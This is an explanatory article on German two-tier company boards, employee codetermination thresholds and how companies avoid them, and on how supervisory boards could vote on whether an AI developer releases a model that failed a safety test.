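# German two-tier boards and employee codetermination in technology and AI companies

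## How a German company is governed

German law splits the direction of a large company between two boards. A management board (Vorstand) runs the business. A supervisory board (Aufsichtsrat) appoints the managers, oversees their work and can dismiss them. Employees elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with more than 500 employees in Germany and half of it in companies with more than 2,000, an arrangement called codetermination.

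Codetermination began in coal and steel, but the general rules mostly apply regardless of what a company makes. Unless its purpose is mainly scientific, charitable or similar, a software company or AI developer is covered on the same terms as a car maker. The influence its employees could have through a supervisory board seat, on the safety of an AI model or any other matter, depends on ordinary company law, and first on the company's legal form.

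### Three legal forms

The Aktiengesellschaft (AG) is the German stock corporation. Under section 1 of the *Stock Corporation Act* (1965), it is a legal person, and its creditors can claim only against its assets. Founders need share capital of at least €50,000. The form suits companies that want to raise large sums on the general capital market, because buyers of shares take on no further obligations and can easily sell their shares, according to *AG (english)*, a guide by the Frankfurt chamber of commerce, IHK Frankfurt am Main.

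The Gesellschaft mit beschränkter Haftung (GmbH), or limited liability company, is the usual choice for a start-up. It needs only €25,000 in capital and gives its owners much more control. They ordinarily appoint the managing directors by simple majority, can remove them, and can instruct them on how to run the business. *Einzelfragen zu Unternehmensbeteiligungen der öffentlichen Hand* (2026), from the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), calls the shareholders' meeting the highest organ of a GmbH because it can take over powers from the other organs or delegate its own. A GmbH does not need a supervisory board until it exceeds the staff threshold, so a young AI company with two hundred people normally has no board on which employees could sit.

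The Societas Europaea (SE) is a stock corporation under EU law. It gives a company one structure across the EU and the European Economic Area, and makes it easier to merge across borders or move the head office. An SE may have two boards, as in Germany, or a single administrative board. The German codetermination laws do not apply to it. Instead, the company negotiates an agreement with a special body that represents the employees, and as a general principle the SE keeps the previous level of employee seats, according to *Corporate Governance 2026*, a guide for practising lawyers (Nase and Neumann 2026). SAP, the business-software company, moved from AG to SE when its employees already held half the supervisory seats. A company that becomes an SE while it is still small may have few or no employee seats to preserve.

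### Two boards instead of one

The Stock Corporation Act requires an AG to make and carry out its decisions through three organs: the shareholders' meeting, the supervisory board and the management board.

The shareholders' meeting (Hauptversammlung) elects the shareholders' members of the supervisory board and decides fundamental matters, such as changes to the articles of association (the company's constitution), increases or cuts in capital, and the winding-up of the company. It cannot tell the managers how to run the business.

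The management board leads the company on its own responsibility. The shareholders' meeting, large shareholders, the supervisory board and outsiders cannot give it orders. It represents the company in court and in contracts. If it has several members, they must all agree on management decisions by default. German law has no office of chief executive, and Nase and Neumann note that titles like CEO and CFO carry no special rights. The board usually has a chair or spokesperson, and members are appointed for at most five years at a time.

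The supervisory board has at least three members, and the articles of association may raise the number to nine, 15 or 21, depending on the size of the share capital. A board on which employees hold half the seats has at least twelve. The supervisory board's main duty is to monitor the management board. It also appoints and dismisses the managers, can set their rules of procedure, examines the annual accounts, and represents the company in dealings with individual managers. Certain kinds of decision need its approval. It may not manage the company itself, and nobody may sit on both boards at once. Employee members have the same rights and duties as members elected by shareholders, and neither group is bound by instructions.

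A shareholder of an AG who objects to what the managers are doing therefore cannot order them to stop. The shareholder has to get sympathetic people elected to the supervisory board, and they have to persuade the managers, withhold an approval or appoint new managers. Codetermination also gives employees representatives on that board.

American and British companies usually have a single board, where the chief executive and sometimes other executives sit with outside directors. This board both sets the company's strategy and judges how well the executives carry it out. The outside directors hear the executives argue for a plan before it is decided, but they later have to judge plans they voted for. German law addresses this conflict by giving management and supervision to separate boards. This leaves supervisors less informed, because they rely on managers' reports for much of what they know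 and usually get involved late, when there is a proposal to approve or a failure to investigate.

An employee on a German supervisory board oversees the people who decide what the company builds. Employee members could help make those decisions only in an SE with a single administrative board, which sets the company's course.

### Works councils and board seats

German employees have a second and older channel of influence, the works council (Betriebsrat). The staff of a workplace elect it, and it has no seat in the company's management. Both channels are called Mitbestimmung in German, which causes confusion. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste's *Grundzüge der Unternehmensmitbestimmung in Deutschland* (2026) describes the supervisory board as dealing with the overall interests of the company, including its planning and direction, and the works council as taking part in social, staffing and economic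 matters and in questions of daily life and cooperation at work.

Works councils go back to the Weimar Republic. According to *Works Constitution in Germany*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, a 1920 law gave employee representatives rights to information and consultation, the Works Constitution Act of 1952 renewed them, and the Act of 1972, which is still in force, added rights of consent. On matters that need consent, the employer can act only if the works council agrees. If the two cannot agree, an arbitration board decides, according to the Business Location Center's guide for investors, *German Works Council Constitution Act*. The right of consent is therefore strong but not a veto, because the employer can still win before the board.

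Suppose a company with both a works council and employee members on its supervisory board plans to install an AI tool that listens to its support staff's calls and scores each of them. In the same month, it also plans to sell its customers a new AI model that, in the company's own tests, gave usable help to people writing malicious software.

The works council has strong rights over the first plan. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act requires its consent to technical devices "intended" to monitor employees' conduct or performance. Courts have read "intended" broadly. Gehrmann, Holdampf-Wendel and colleagues explain in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung*, a guide from the digital industry association Bitkom, that a device need only be objectively suitable for monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms, lists cases in which courts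 have applied this reading to uphold the works council's right over an Outlook calendar, an Excel spreadsheet, a Facebook page and a Twitter account. A tool that scores phone calls falls under the rule much more clearly than any of these.

If an employer goes ahead anyway, the works council can ask a labour court for an injunction that stops the rollout or suspends a system already in use, and a court may find that employees did not have to follow instructions based on the system. *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a checklist from the American law firm Covington, rates the monitoring rule as high risk for employers. Covington and Bitkom both write for the employers' side, which has reasons to emphasize the burden, but their account of the rule agrees with the case law.

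The employer must also tell the works council about planned AI systems early, hand over the necessary documents, and discuss the effects on employees. If the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, the law treats an outside expert as necessary, so the employer cannot refuse one on the grounds that the council already knows enough. The two sides must still agree on who the expert is and what the advice costs. Guidelines for hiring, transfers and dismissals need the council's consent even when an AI system helped to draw them up. Covington gives the example of a tool that selects employees for redundancy, and says a general assistant such as Microsoft Copilot would not usually trigger this right.

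Courts have limited the monitoring rule. The Hamburg labour court held in January 2024 that it did not cover employees' use of ChatGPT through a web browser; Gehrmann and colleagues cite the case for the principle that the rule does not apply where the employer has no access to the employees' data. In December 2024 the regional labour court of Hesse held that data protection law lies outside the rule, so a works council cannot use it to force terms on, for example, how long the employer stores personal data. The EU's AI Act will require employers to inform employee representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work, but amendments that took effect in July 2026 moved the start of the high-risk rules for such systems to December 2027, as The National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". Germany's governing coalition wants employers to be able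 to introduce AI more quickly, and Covington expects employers' associations and unions to work out proposals that could change some of the works council's rights.

None of this gives the works council power over the second plan. Its rights concern employees' conduct, hours, health and monitoring at work, and a customer's use of the model affects none of these. If the company's own programmers also use the model, and the employer can read their prompts, the council can insist on rules for that use, but it would have no right to block the sale.

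The management board decides whether to sell an AI model, and the supervisory board oversees that decision. An employee member of the supervisory board can press for a report on the model's tests, ask why the managers think it is fit to sell, and vote on the launch if the board has made such launches subject to its approval. Employees can check what an AI developer releases, as opposed to how it treats its staff, only through their seats on the supervisory board.

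### Where the laws came from, and what they were for

The oldest codetermination law still in force is the coal and steel law of 1951. It followed a compromise between Konrad Adenauer, the first chancellor of West Germany, and the union leader Hans Böckler that preserved equal representation in coal and steel "but not beyond", according to *Works Constitution Act* in the online collection German History in Documents and Images. The law covers mining, iron and steel companies with more than 1,000 employees. Its standard board has five members from the shareholder side, five from the employee side, and a neutral eleventh member whom both sides must agree on and who breaks ties.

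Outside coal and steel, the Works Constitution Act of October 1952 gave employees only a third of the supervisory seats, a rule now set out in the One-Third Participation Act of 2004. The Codetermination Act of 1976 raised the share to half for large companies in every industry, but without the neutral member. When a vote is tied, the chair can cast a second vote, and the shareholders' side can normally ensure that the chair is one of their own.

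The stated reasons for these laws go beyond the wages and conditions that unions bargain over. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste, citing the 1970 report of an official commission on codetermination, list protecting employees' dignity, giving capital and labour equal rights, democratising and controlling economic power, and encouraging socially minded company policy. The metalworkers' union IG Metall makes the democratic argument more bluntly in *Co-determination Laws* (2018): "Democracy must not end at the factory gate."

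Dignity and equality concern the employees themselves, and none of the listed aims is to protect customers or members of the public whom a product might harm. Controlling economic power comes closest because it concerns what a powerful company may do to people in general, so a case for employee seats as a safeguard on AI would probably have to start there. But wanting a counterweight to the owners of large companies is very different from expecting employee representatives on the board to act as safety inspectors.

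Employers challenged the 1976 Act before the Federal Constitutional Court, which upheld it on 1 March 1979. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste cite this judgment and two others for the principle that the German constitution prescribes no particular economic order, and that the legislature may follow whatever economic policy it thinks right so long as it respects the constitution. Parliament chose codetermination and can therefore revise it. Complaints about the cost and effort of codetermination died down after the ruling and stayed quiet until about 2000. Today most of the argument is about European law, above all the SE.

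## When employees get board seats: the 500 and 2,000 thresholds

Codetermination applies to German companies in two stages, first when they pass 500 employees and again when they pass 2,000. The main difficulty is deciding who counts as an employee, and of which company. The owners of a growing company have considerable control over this.

### A third of the seats, then half

The *Act on One-Third Participation of Employees in the Supervisory Board* (2004, English text from the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection) covers AGs, GmbHs, cooperatives, some mutual insurers and partnerships limited by shares (stock corporations with at least one personally liable partner). It applies once they usually have more than 500 employees. An AG above that threshold must give employees a third of the seats on its supervisory board, and a GmbH without a supervisory board must create one.

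The 2004 Act sets no size for the board, so a company can have the legal minimum of three members, one of them an employee. If employees have only one or two seats, the company's own staff must fill them. If they have three or more, at least two must go to the company's own staff. Outsiders such as union officials can hold the rest, but unions are not guaranteed a seat. Works councils and groups of employees nominate the candidates, and the staff elect them directly by majority vote.

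AGs registered before 10 August 1994 must give employees a third of the seats even if they have fewer than 500 staff, unless one person owns all the shares or the shareholders are related by blood or marriage. A young AI company would fall under this rule only if it moved its business into an old AG, for instance to get a stock exchange listing.

The Codetermination Act, or *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (1976), applies to AGs, GmbHs, cooperatives and partnerships limited by shares that usually have more than 2,000 employees. It fixes the size of the board and reserves some of the employee seats for union representatives:

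| Employees | Board members | Employee seats | Of these, union seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,001 to 10,000 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 10,001 to 20,000 | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| More than 20,000 | 20 | 10 | 3 |

A company may choose a larger board from the table than its staff numbers require. Unions propose candidates for their seats, but the workforce or its delegates elect them. A union can take part only if it is represented in the company or in a group company whose staff also vote. The company's own employees fill the other employee seats, one of which must go to an executive (leitender Angestellter), a senior employee with managerial powers. Staff normally vote directly in companies with up to 8,000 employees and through elected delegates in larger ones.

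### Who counts as an employee

Both thresholds refer to the number of people a company "usually" employs (in der Regel), so a short hiring spree does not bring a company under either Act, and a temporary dip does not release it. In a court case in the Bavarian state's legal database, Gesetze Bayern (2021), a company gave notice in March 2020 that the 2004 Act no longer applied to it. Its management stated that the company had usually had more than 500 employees in 2017, that job cuts in 2019 had left fewer than 400, and that it did not expect to exceed 400 in 2020 or afterwards.

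Executives count towards the 2,000-employee threshold but not the 500-employee one. This small difference can decide a borderline case. Company databases rarely list executives separately, so researchers looking for companies above the lower threshold searched from 550 employees upwards, according to *Erosion der Unternehmensmitbestimmung* (Sick 2024), a report for the union-linked Hans Böckler Foundation.

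Neither threshold is expressly limited to employees in Germany. Courts and legal writers had long counted only those employees, but in 2015 the regional court in Frankfurt rejected that view in a case about the stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse. The company had 3,811 employees, of whom 1,624 worked in Germany (GvW, 2015). Employees were entitled to a third of the seats if only staff in Germany counted, and to half if staff abroad counted as well.

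A more radical challenge was already on its way to the Court of Justice of the EU. Konrad Erzberger owned shares in the travel group TUI, which employed more than 10,000 people in Germany and almost 40,000 in other EU countries. Only the staff in Germany could vote for the employee members of the supervisory board or stand for election. Erzberger argued that excluding the others made the 1976 Act incompatible with EU law, so the Act could not apply and TUI's board should consist of shareholder representatives alone. His case reached the Court of Justice through a Berlin court, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz.

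The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the challenge in July 2017, ruling that excluding staff abroad from supervisory board elections does not infringe the free movement of workers (*The German Law on employee participation is compatible with EU law*, 2017). Staff who have always worked for a foreign subsidiary have not moved between countries, so the rules on free movement do not help them. An employee who transfers from Germany to a subsidiary elsewhere loses the vote, but EU law does not guarantee that a move will leave every employment right unchanged.

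The ruling concerned the right to vote and stand for election, and did not decide whether staff abroad count towards the thresholds. In May 2018, the Frankfurt Higher Regional Court held that employees of foreign subsidiaries do not count towards the 1976 Act's threshold, according to the law firm FGvW's *Number of employees in Germany alone decisive for co-determination on Supervisory Board*.

An AI developer could therefore have its head office in Munich and several thousand engineers in London and Zurich without having to give employees any board seats. It could still choose to let those engineers vote. According to a 2017 comment on the Oxford Law Blogs, TUI was free to let its workers abroad vote, and laws in countries such as Sweden and France might give some of them board representation there. In 2022 the legal scholar Behme proposed counting staff abroad but raising the thresholds,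 for example to 1,000 and 5,000, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. Parliament has not adopted this proposal.

### Whose employees they are

Large companies usually consist of many legal entities, and a parent with only thirty employees of its own may have subsidiaries that employ thousands. The two Acts treat this very differently, but summaries often don't make this clear.

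Under section 5 of the 1976 Act, the staff of every company in a group count as employees of the company that controls it. According to Deloitte, a majority of the shares or votes is enough for control. A parent that shares ownership with others can sometimes avoid this rule by signing an agreement to give up control, but a sole owner cannot.

The 1976 Act can also apply when a group's parent company, such as an American corporation, falls outside it. If the parent controls German subsidiaries through a German AG or GmbH, the subsidiaries' staff count as employees of that German company. An American AI developer whose German holding company had 2,100 German staff, counted this way, would have to set up a parity board at the holding company, even if it made all decisions about its models in California.

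Under section 2 of the 2004 Act, a subsidiary's staff may vote for the employee members of the parent's supervisory board. But they count towards the parent's 500-employee threshold only if the subsidiary has a control agreement with the parent, which places the subsidiary's management under the parent's direction, or if the parent has formally integrated the subsidiary under company law. The overview by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste leaves out this condition and states that group staff count towards the threshold. The text of the Act does not support that reading, and the law firm Buse's *Employee co-determination on the supervisory board* confirms that a group structure alone is not enough.

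Control agreements are less common than they used to be, because the owner of a GmbH can instruct its managers without one and a separate profit-transfer agreement now secures the tax advantages of a group. Sick estimates that at least 750 companies, about 500 of them GmbHs, have no employee seats because their subsidiaries' staff do not count.

Some companies have deliberately used this gap. Wirecard, the payments company that later collapsed in a fraud scandal, had control and profit-transfer agreements with its subsidiaries. As its total staff approached 500, it replaced them with agreements on profit transfer alone. Other groups have divided their staff among companies that each stay below the threshold. This does little to help a parent avoid codetermination if its group has more than 2,000 staff, because the 1976 Act counts the group's staff together.

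### Limited partnerships

Many German businesses are a GmbH & Co. KG rather than an AG or a GmbH. This is a limited partnership (Kommanditgesellschaft, KG), in which at least one partner must be liable for all the debts. A GmbH takes that role, so no individual has unlimited liability. The owners join as limited partners and usually own the GmbH too.

The 2004 Act does not cover limited partnerships. A GmbH & Co. KG with 1,900 employees does not have to give them any board seats, whereas an ordinary GmbH of the same size must give them a third.

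Above 2,000 employees the 1976 Act closes part of this gap. If the partners who hold most of the partnership also hold most of the GmbH, the partnership's staff count as employees of the GmbH, which must then form a parity board. This rule does not apply if the GmbH has its own business with more than 500 employees, or if the liable partner has a legal form that the Act does not list, such as a foreign company, a foundation or an SE. An owner can therefore avoid the parity board by replacing the German GmbH with its Dutch equivalent, a B.V., without changing the business itself. Sick's figures for 2022 include 72 companies above the 2,000 mark with a foreign company as the liable partner, and only 14 limited partnerships with a parity board at the liable partner.

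### An AI company grows from 450 to 2,300 employees

An AI developer might start as an ordinary GmbH, owned by its founders and investors, with 450 employees in Germany and 400 abroad. It needs no supervisory board, because only the employees in Germany count toward the 500 threshold.

Suppose a company has 400 employees abroad and 520 in Germany, including 25 executives. Executives do not count under the One-Third Participation Act of 2004, so the count is 495, below the 500 threshold, and the company does not have to give employees board seats. If it grows to 600 employees in Germany, including 30 executives, the count rises to 570. The company must then set up a supervisory board, and if it chooses the minimum of three members, one must be an employee. The employees abroad cannot vote for that member.

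The company, which by then has 1,400 employees in Germany, moves them all into three wholly owned subsidiaries, with 480 in research, 470 in cloud services and 450 in sales. The parent keeps only its managing directors. If it signs control agreements with the subsidiaries, all 1,400 employees count towards its threshold and they keep their third of the supervisory board seats. Without such agreements, the parent has no employees for the purposes of the 2004 Act, and each subsidiary is below 500. The employees then have no right to board seats, even though the company's German workforce has more than doubled since it set up the board.

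When the group reaches 1,900 employees, its three subsidiaries have 700, 650 and 550. Each now needs a supervisory board with a third of the seats for employees. The parent, whose managers decide which models to build, still doesn't need one.

If a group has 2,300 employees in Germany, with 900, 800 and 600 in its subsidiaries, the 1976 Act applies to the parent. The Act counts all of these employees, whether or not the parent has control agreements with the subsidiaries. The parent must form a supervisory board of twelve, with six seats for employees. Four of those seats go to staff of the group, including one executive employee, and two go to union representatives. The subsidiaries keep their own supervisory boards, where employees hold one third of the seats.

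The founders could have lawfully avoided the last step. If they had turned the GmbH into an SE at 450 employees, it would normally still have no employee seats at 2,300. If they had chosen a limited partnership with a Dutch B.V. as the general partner, the 1976 Act would not have applied.

### How a board changes, and why many never do

Under the Stock Corporation Act, a company that hires its 501st or 2,001st employee keeps its supervisory board as it is until a formal procedure, called status proceedings (Statusverfahren), has settled which law applies. The same procedure applies to a GmbH that needs its first supervisory board.

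If the managers conclude that the board no longer matches the law, they must promptly publish a notice in the Federal Gazette naming the rules they think apply. The notice takes effect unless someone entitled to object goes to court within a month. If the managers do nothing, or somebody disputes which law applies or the number of staff, works councils, unions and shareholders, among others, can ask a court to decide. Erzberger's case began this way, as a shareholder's attempt to remove employees from a board. Employees can also win such cases. In June 2019 the Federal Court of Justice dismissed an appeal against a ruling that a company must form a parity board because it regularly had more than 2,000 staff (Omnilex legal database, 2019).

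Managers who fail to start the procedure breach their duties, but Sick finds no serious penalty for this in the law. Enforcement is left to employees and unions, who first need to find out how many people the company employs and in which subsidiaries. Even if they do, the owners can lawfully avoid employee seats by changing the company's legal form. In 2023 a union announced status proceedings against the company behind the food delivery service Lieferando, which had more than 10,000 employees in Germany. The company then became a limited partnership with a Dutch B.V. as the liable partner. The German subsidiary of the clothing chain H&M had made the same change when its works councils tried to obtain employee seats.

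Some companies barely hide that they are breaking codetermination law. Unlisted companies have to publish targets for the share of women in their governing bodies only if they are subject to codetermination, yet Sick found companies that publish these targets and have no employee seats.

The Hans Böckler Foundation commissioned the most complete count of companies with more than 2,000 employees in Germany from a research institute at the University of Jena. The data run to the end of 2022, but the number of parity boards is from a year earlier. The count excludes companies exempt because of their scientific, charitable or similar purpose, and the few covered by the coal and steel laws.

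| | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Parity board | 638 (67.5%) | 656 (60.5%) |
| Lawful avoidance | 194 (20.5%) | 256 (23.6%) |
| Law ignored | 113 (12.0%) | 172 (15.9%) |
| Total | 945 | 1,084 |

The 428 companies that had no parity board despite their size employed at least 2.45 million people in Germany. The label "avoidance" covers every company whose legal structure keeps it outside the 1976 Act, including those that chose the structure for other reasons. Of the 172 companies that ignored the law, 60% were family-owned. None was listed on a stock exchange, perhaps partly because investors and the press watch listed companies more closely. An AI start-up that grows large on private capital would not face the same scrutiny.

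The foundation has an interest in these numbers because it campaigns for stronger codetermination. A Hans-Böckler-Stiftung press release on the Erzberger ruling shows that the head of the German Trade Union Confederation also chaired its board in 2017. The researchers, not courts, judged which companies were breaking the law, and in rare cases they had to estimate staff numbers. Even so, the figures for avoidance and non-compliance are probably minimums, because the foundation's list of parity boards should be complete, while many subsidiaries publish no accounts of their own and so never came to the researchers' attention. The rise since 2019 is less certain, because Sick concedes that some companies in the 2022 count may have been missed in 2019.

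Compliance looks worse at the lower threshold, where most growing technology companies would first have to give employees board seats. The Jena researchers found 1,470 companies with employee seats under the 2004 Act and more than 800 that should have had them but did not. They could check only companies that publish separate accounts, so the true number of noncompliant companies is probably higher. In a sample of companies with more than 550 employees, 29% of AGs but only 13% of GmbHs had boards with one-third employee representation.

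## What a supervisory board can block, and who wins the vote

Employees who win seats on the supervisory board can use only its powers. The Stock Corporation Act lets the board choose the managers, question them, inspect the company's records and require its approval for certain decisions. On a parity board, however, the shareholders' side can win almost any vote if it stays united.

### Powers over the managers

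The board's strongest power is choosing the managers, but this power is hard to use in the middle of a dispute. Under section 84 of the Act, the board can dismiss a manager early only for "grave cause" (in juris's English translation), such as a gross breach of duty, inability to run the company properly, or a vote of no confidence by the shareholders' meeting. Without grave cause, the board has to wait for the manager's term to end. A disagreement about how much risk to take would probably not be enough. A dismissal takes effect at once and stands until a court declares it invalid in a final judgment, although the manager may still claim pay under the employment contract.

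The board also sets the managers' pay. In a listed company, the pay system must name any non-financial criteria for bonuses, so a board could tie part of a bonus to safety test results.

Section 90 requires the managers to report on their plans at least once a year and on the course of business at least once a quarter. They must also report transactions that could significantly affect profits or liquidity, if possible early enough for the board to respond before they go ahead. Product safety is not a listed topic. A failed safety test on an important model might be reported because it threatens profits. It might also count as an "important event", which the managers have to report only to the chair, who then has until the next meeting to tell the other members. Otherwise, the board has to ask for a report, which it can do at any time on almost any of the company's affairs.

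A board that doubts the managers' account can inspect the company's books, records and assets under Section 111(2). It can also assign this job to individual members or hire outside experts for particular tasks. An AI model is one of the company's assets, so the board could probably hire a testing laboratory to examine it and the records of the failed test. This requires a vote of the full board, so the employee members cannot commission the laboratory on their own.

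In companies that the law classes as public-interest entities, including large listed companies, audit committee members can also put questions directly to the heads of the departments responsible for matters such as internal controls and risk management. The questions go through the committee's chair. The management board must be told promptly, but the department heads answer the questions themselves.

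### The consent list

Under section 111(4), the articles of association or the supervisory board must specify types of business that the managers may carry out only with the board's consent. The Act itself requires consent for a few other matters, such as loans to managers and, in listed companies, large deals with related parties. It does not require consent for the release of a product.

The law does not specify what goes on the list of decisions that need the supervisory board's approval. Leuchters and Gieseke (2023), in *Rechte und Pflichten des Aufsichtsrats*, a guide for new board members from the Hans Böckler Foundation, give examples such as the principles of business strategy, investment in research or development, closing a plant, buying another company, and loans above a certain size. None of their examples is a product release, so an AI company would have to add releases to its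 list, perhaps for any model above a set level of capability.

The list may not cover everyday business. According to Leuchters and Gieseke, the decisions on it should carry special weight for the company, such as those that fundamentally change its prospects or exposure to risk. A clause covering every software update would go too far, but the release of a major new model could plausibly qualify. The board can also vote to require its consent for a single decision that is not on the list, typically in a crisis, according to Leuchters and Gieseke.

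### Where the board's power stops

Section 76 makes the management board responsible for running the company, and section 111(4) forbids transferring management to the supervisory board. The supervisory board can therefore refuse a release, but it cannot order more tests or choose a different launch date. It can, however, keep refusing until the managers have done the tests. According to Leuchters and Gieseke, it must also leave the managers wide discretion in business decisions and may generally rely on the managers' reports.

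If the managers sell the model without the required consent, the sales contracts are still valid, because Section 82 rules out any limit on the management board's power to represent the company. But the managers have breached their duty, so they must compensate the company for any damage and must prove any claim that they acted with due care. Defying a refusal might also give the supervisory board the grave cause it needs to dismiss them. Neither compensation nor dismissal would recover copies of the model that customers had already downloaded.

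The managers can also lawfully get around a refusal by asking the shareholders' meeting to consent instead. Consent requires three quarters of the votes cast, and the articles of association cannot raise that threshold. Founders who cast 80% of the votes at an AI company can therefore override the supervisory board whenever the managers ask them to, but an investor who casts 30% can uphold the refusal by voting against consent.

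Managers have their own reason to prefer the shareholders' approval. Under section 93, they are not liable to the company for an action based on a lawful resolution of the shareholders' meeting, but the supervisory board's approval does not protect them from this liability.

Both boards of an AG act independently of the shareholders unless the company has entered into a control agreement with its parent, according to Lexology's *Corporate Governance* (2022). An AI developer organized as an AG could therefore have two boards in Germany and still take instructions from a parent company abroad.

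### What changes in a GmbH

A GmbH's supervisory board is weaker than an AG's, especially when employees have only a third of the seats. In that case, the shareholders appoint and dismiss the managing directors unless the articles of association provide otherwise. When the 1976 Act applies, the supervisory board has that power, as in an AG.

The parity board of a GmbH is also entitled to less information than the supervisory board of an AG. The *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* lets it demand reports but omits the rules that require an AG's managers to report regularly without being asked. A GmbH board that doesn't arrange regular reports could therefore first learn about a failed safety test from the newspapers. Leuchters and Gieseke argue that a GmbH's board should receive regular reports too, since supervision is meant to prevent mistakes, and they advise boards to write a reporting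 schedule into their rules of procedure.

The shareholders of a GmbH keep their right to instruct the managing directors. They also share supervision with the board, as Gieseke and Sick explain in *Übersicht zu den Rechten und Pflichten des Aufsichtsrats nach dem Mitbestimmungsgesetz* (2022). If the shareholders are worried about a model, they can forbid its release. If they want it released, the managing directors still need the board's consent where the list requires it, but can ask the shareholders to override a refusal. Leuchters and Gieseke say an override needs a two-thirds majority, but the statute requires three quarters, and the 1976 Act applies that rule to GmbHs unchanged.

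An override is often impractical in a listed AG because the company has to call a shareholders' meeting. It is much easier to arrange in a GmbH. If two founders and three investment funds own the company, it may take little more than a few phone calls.

Shareholders of a parity GmbH cannot remove these powers through the articles of association. According to FAU's lecture slides *Aktien- und GmbH-Recht* (2026), the provisions that the 1976 Act borrows from the Stock Corporation Act are mandatory in a GmbH, while the powers of a voluntary supervisory board are open to agreement. The owners of a start-up that sets up a board before the law requires one can therefore decide how much power it has.

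### How a parity board votes

The shareholders' side has the advantage on a parity board because of how the board elects its chair. In the first ballot, the chair and vice-chair each need two thirds of all the seats, or eight votes on a board of twelve. If either falls short, the board holds a second ballot, in which the shareholder members alone choose the chair and the employee members choose the vice-chair. According to IG Metall's *How co-determination works on the supervisory board*, the chair never comes from the employee side. The Act does not forbid an employee-side chair, but shareholder members have little reason to agree to one when they can wait for the second ballot.

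Most decisions need a majority of the votes cast. If a vote is tied, the board votes on the same matter again, and if that vote also ties, the chair may cast a second vote. The Act sets no interval between the ballots, so both can take place at the same meeting. The vice-chair cannot cast this second vote, even when standing in for the chair, but an absent chair can submit it in writing.

Appointing a manager takes longer:

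1. A candidate first needs two thirds of all members' votes, or eight out of twelve.
2. If no candidate reaches that number, a mediation committee has a month to propose someone. It consists of the chair, the vice-chair and one more member from each side. The board then votes again, and seven votes are enough.
3. If that fails too, the board votes a third time, and the chair has two votes.

The same steps apply to dismissals. If the employee members vote together, they can delay an appointment for some weeks and argue their case in the committee, but they cannot prevent it if all six shareholder members vote for it. All six are needed because an appointment requires a majority of the whole board, not just of the votes cast. If one shareholder member abstains, the other five votes and the casting vote total only six, one short of a majority.

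Employee members have no vote on some matters involving subsidiaries. For example, if a parity company owns at least a quarter of an AI developer that also has a parity board, only the shareholder members of the parent's supervisory board decide how the parent votes on who sits on the developer's board.

The coal and steel law gives neither side this advantage, because a neutral member breaks ties. If the two sides disagreed about a dangerous product, the employee members would have to convince the neutral member. Under the 1976 Act, they need a shareholder-elected member to vote with them or be absent.

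### Voting on a model that failed its safety test

Suppose an AI developer, an AG with a parity board of twelve, wants to release a model that failed an internal safety test. The six employee members oppose the release and the six shareholder members support it. In practice the employee side may be less united, because one of its seats belongs to an executive who may well have helped plan the launch.

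Suppose managers want to release a model that failed its test. If model releases are on the consent list, the managers need the supervisory board's approval. If the board splits 6 to 6 on both the first and second ballots, the chair can use the casting vote to approve the release by 7 votes to 6. The employees lose that vote, but because a tie is not enough for approval, the chair has to take personal responsibility for the release. A chair who is unsure can leave the casting vote unused, and the release stays blocked.

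If one shareholder member votes with the employees, the board refuses consent by 7 to 5 and the casting vote is not used. If that member abstains instead, the employees still win by 6 to 5, because only votes cast count. They lose by the same margin if one of their own members abstains and the shareholder members all vote together.

If releases are not on the list, the managers do not need the board's consent. The employee members can propose that the board require its consent for this release, but they need a majority, so a 6 to 6 tie defeats the proposal and the managers can go ahead. With one shareholder member on their side, they can pass the requirement by 7 to 5 and then refuse consent by the same margin. They would also have to do this before the release. A listed company's board has to meet only four times a year, and an unlisted company's board can reduce this to two, so the managers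 could release the model between meetings.

Employees have a much worse chance of winning a vote with a third of the seats. A one-third board's size must be divisible by three, as Nase and Neumann note, so it could also have twelve members, four of them elected by employees. The casting vote under the 1976 Act does not apply there, and the shareholders' side doesn't need it. The table shows how votes turn out on both boards if every member votes.

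| Who opposes the release | Parity board, release on the list | Parity board, release not on the list | One-third board, release on the list | One-third board, release not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee members only | Goes ahead on the casting vote | Goes ahead, proposal ties 6–6 | Goes ahead, 8–4 | Goes ahead, proposal fails 4–8 |
| Employees and one shareholder member | Blocked, 7–5 | Blocked, 7–5 | Goes ahead, 7–5 | Goes ahead, proposal fails 5–7 |
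| Employees and two shareholder members | Blocked, 8–4 | Blocked, 8–4 | Blocked by a 6–6 tie | Goes ahead, proposal ties 6–6 |
| Employees and three shareholder members | Blocked, 9–3 | Blocked, 9–3 | Blocked, 7–5 | Blocked, 7–5 |

A 6–6 tie on the one-third board blocks the release unless the company's articles of association give the chair a casting vote. On the smallest board, with one employee member and two shareholder members, the employee member needs only one shareholder member to vote the same way.

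It helps the employee members a lot if the release is already on the list of decisions that need the board's consent. The managers then have to bring it to the board, and the chair has to resolve a tied vote that would otherwise be a defeat for the employee members. But the full board decides what goes on the list, and the chair's casting vote applies to that decision as well. The board can also leave individual requests for consent to a committee, and the 1976 Act guarantees equal numbers of employee and shareholder members only on the mediation committee.

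A shareholder representative who votes with the employees risks removal. Unless the articles require a larger majority, three quarters of the votes cast at a shareholders' meeting can remove a member whom the shareholders freely elected. Founders with enough votes to override the board's refusal therefore normally have enough to replace the member whose vote made the refusal possible.

### What one outvoted member can do

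Gieseke and Sick say a single board member can enforce the right to information at any time and on any of the company's affairs. Under section 90(3), an employee member who hears of a failed test can demand a report on it, which the managers must give to the whole board. The report can matter even if the employee members are sure to lose the vote, because the shareholder members would then have to approve the release knowing about the test, and they too are liable to the company if they neglect their duties.

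Any member can also demand a meeting, stating its purpose and the reasons. The chair must call it without delay, and it must take place within two weeks of the call. If the chair does nothing, the member can call the meeting and set its agenda. The demand does not suspend the managers' powers, so if the model is due out next Monday, it will probably be released before the board meets.

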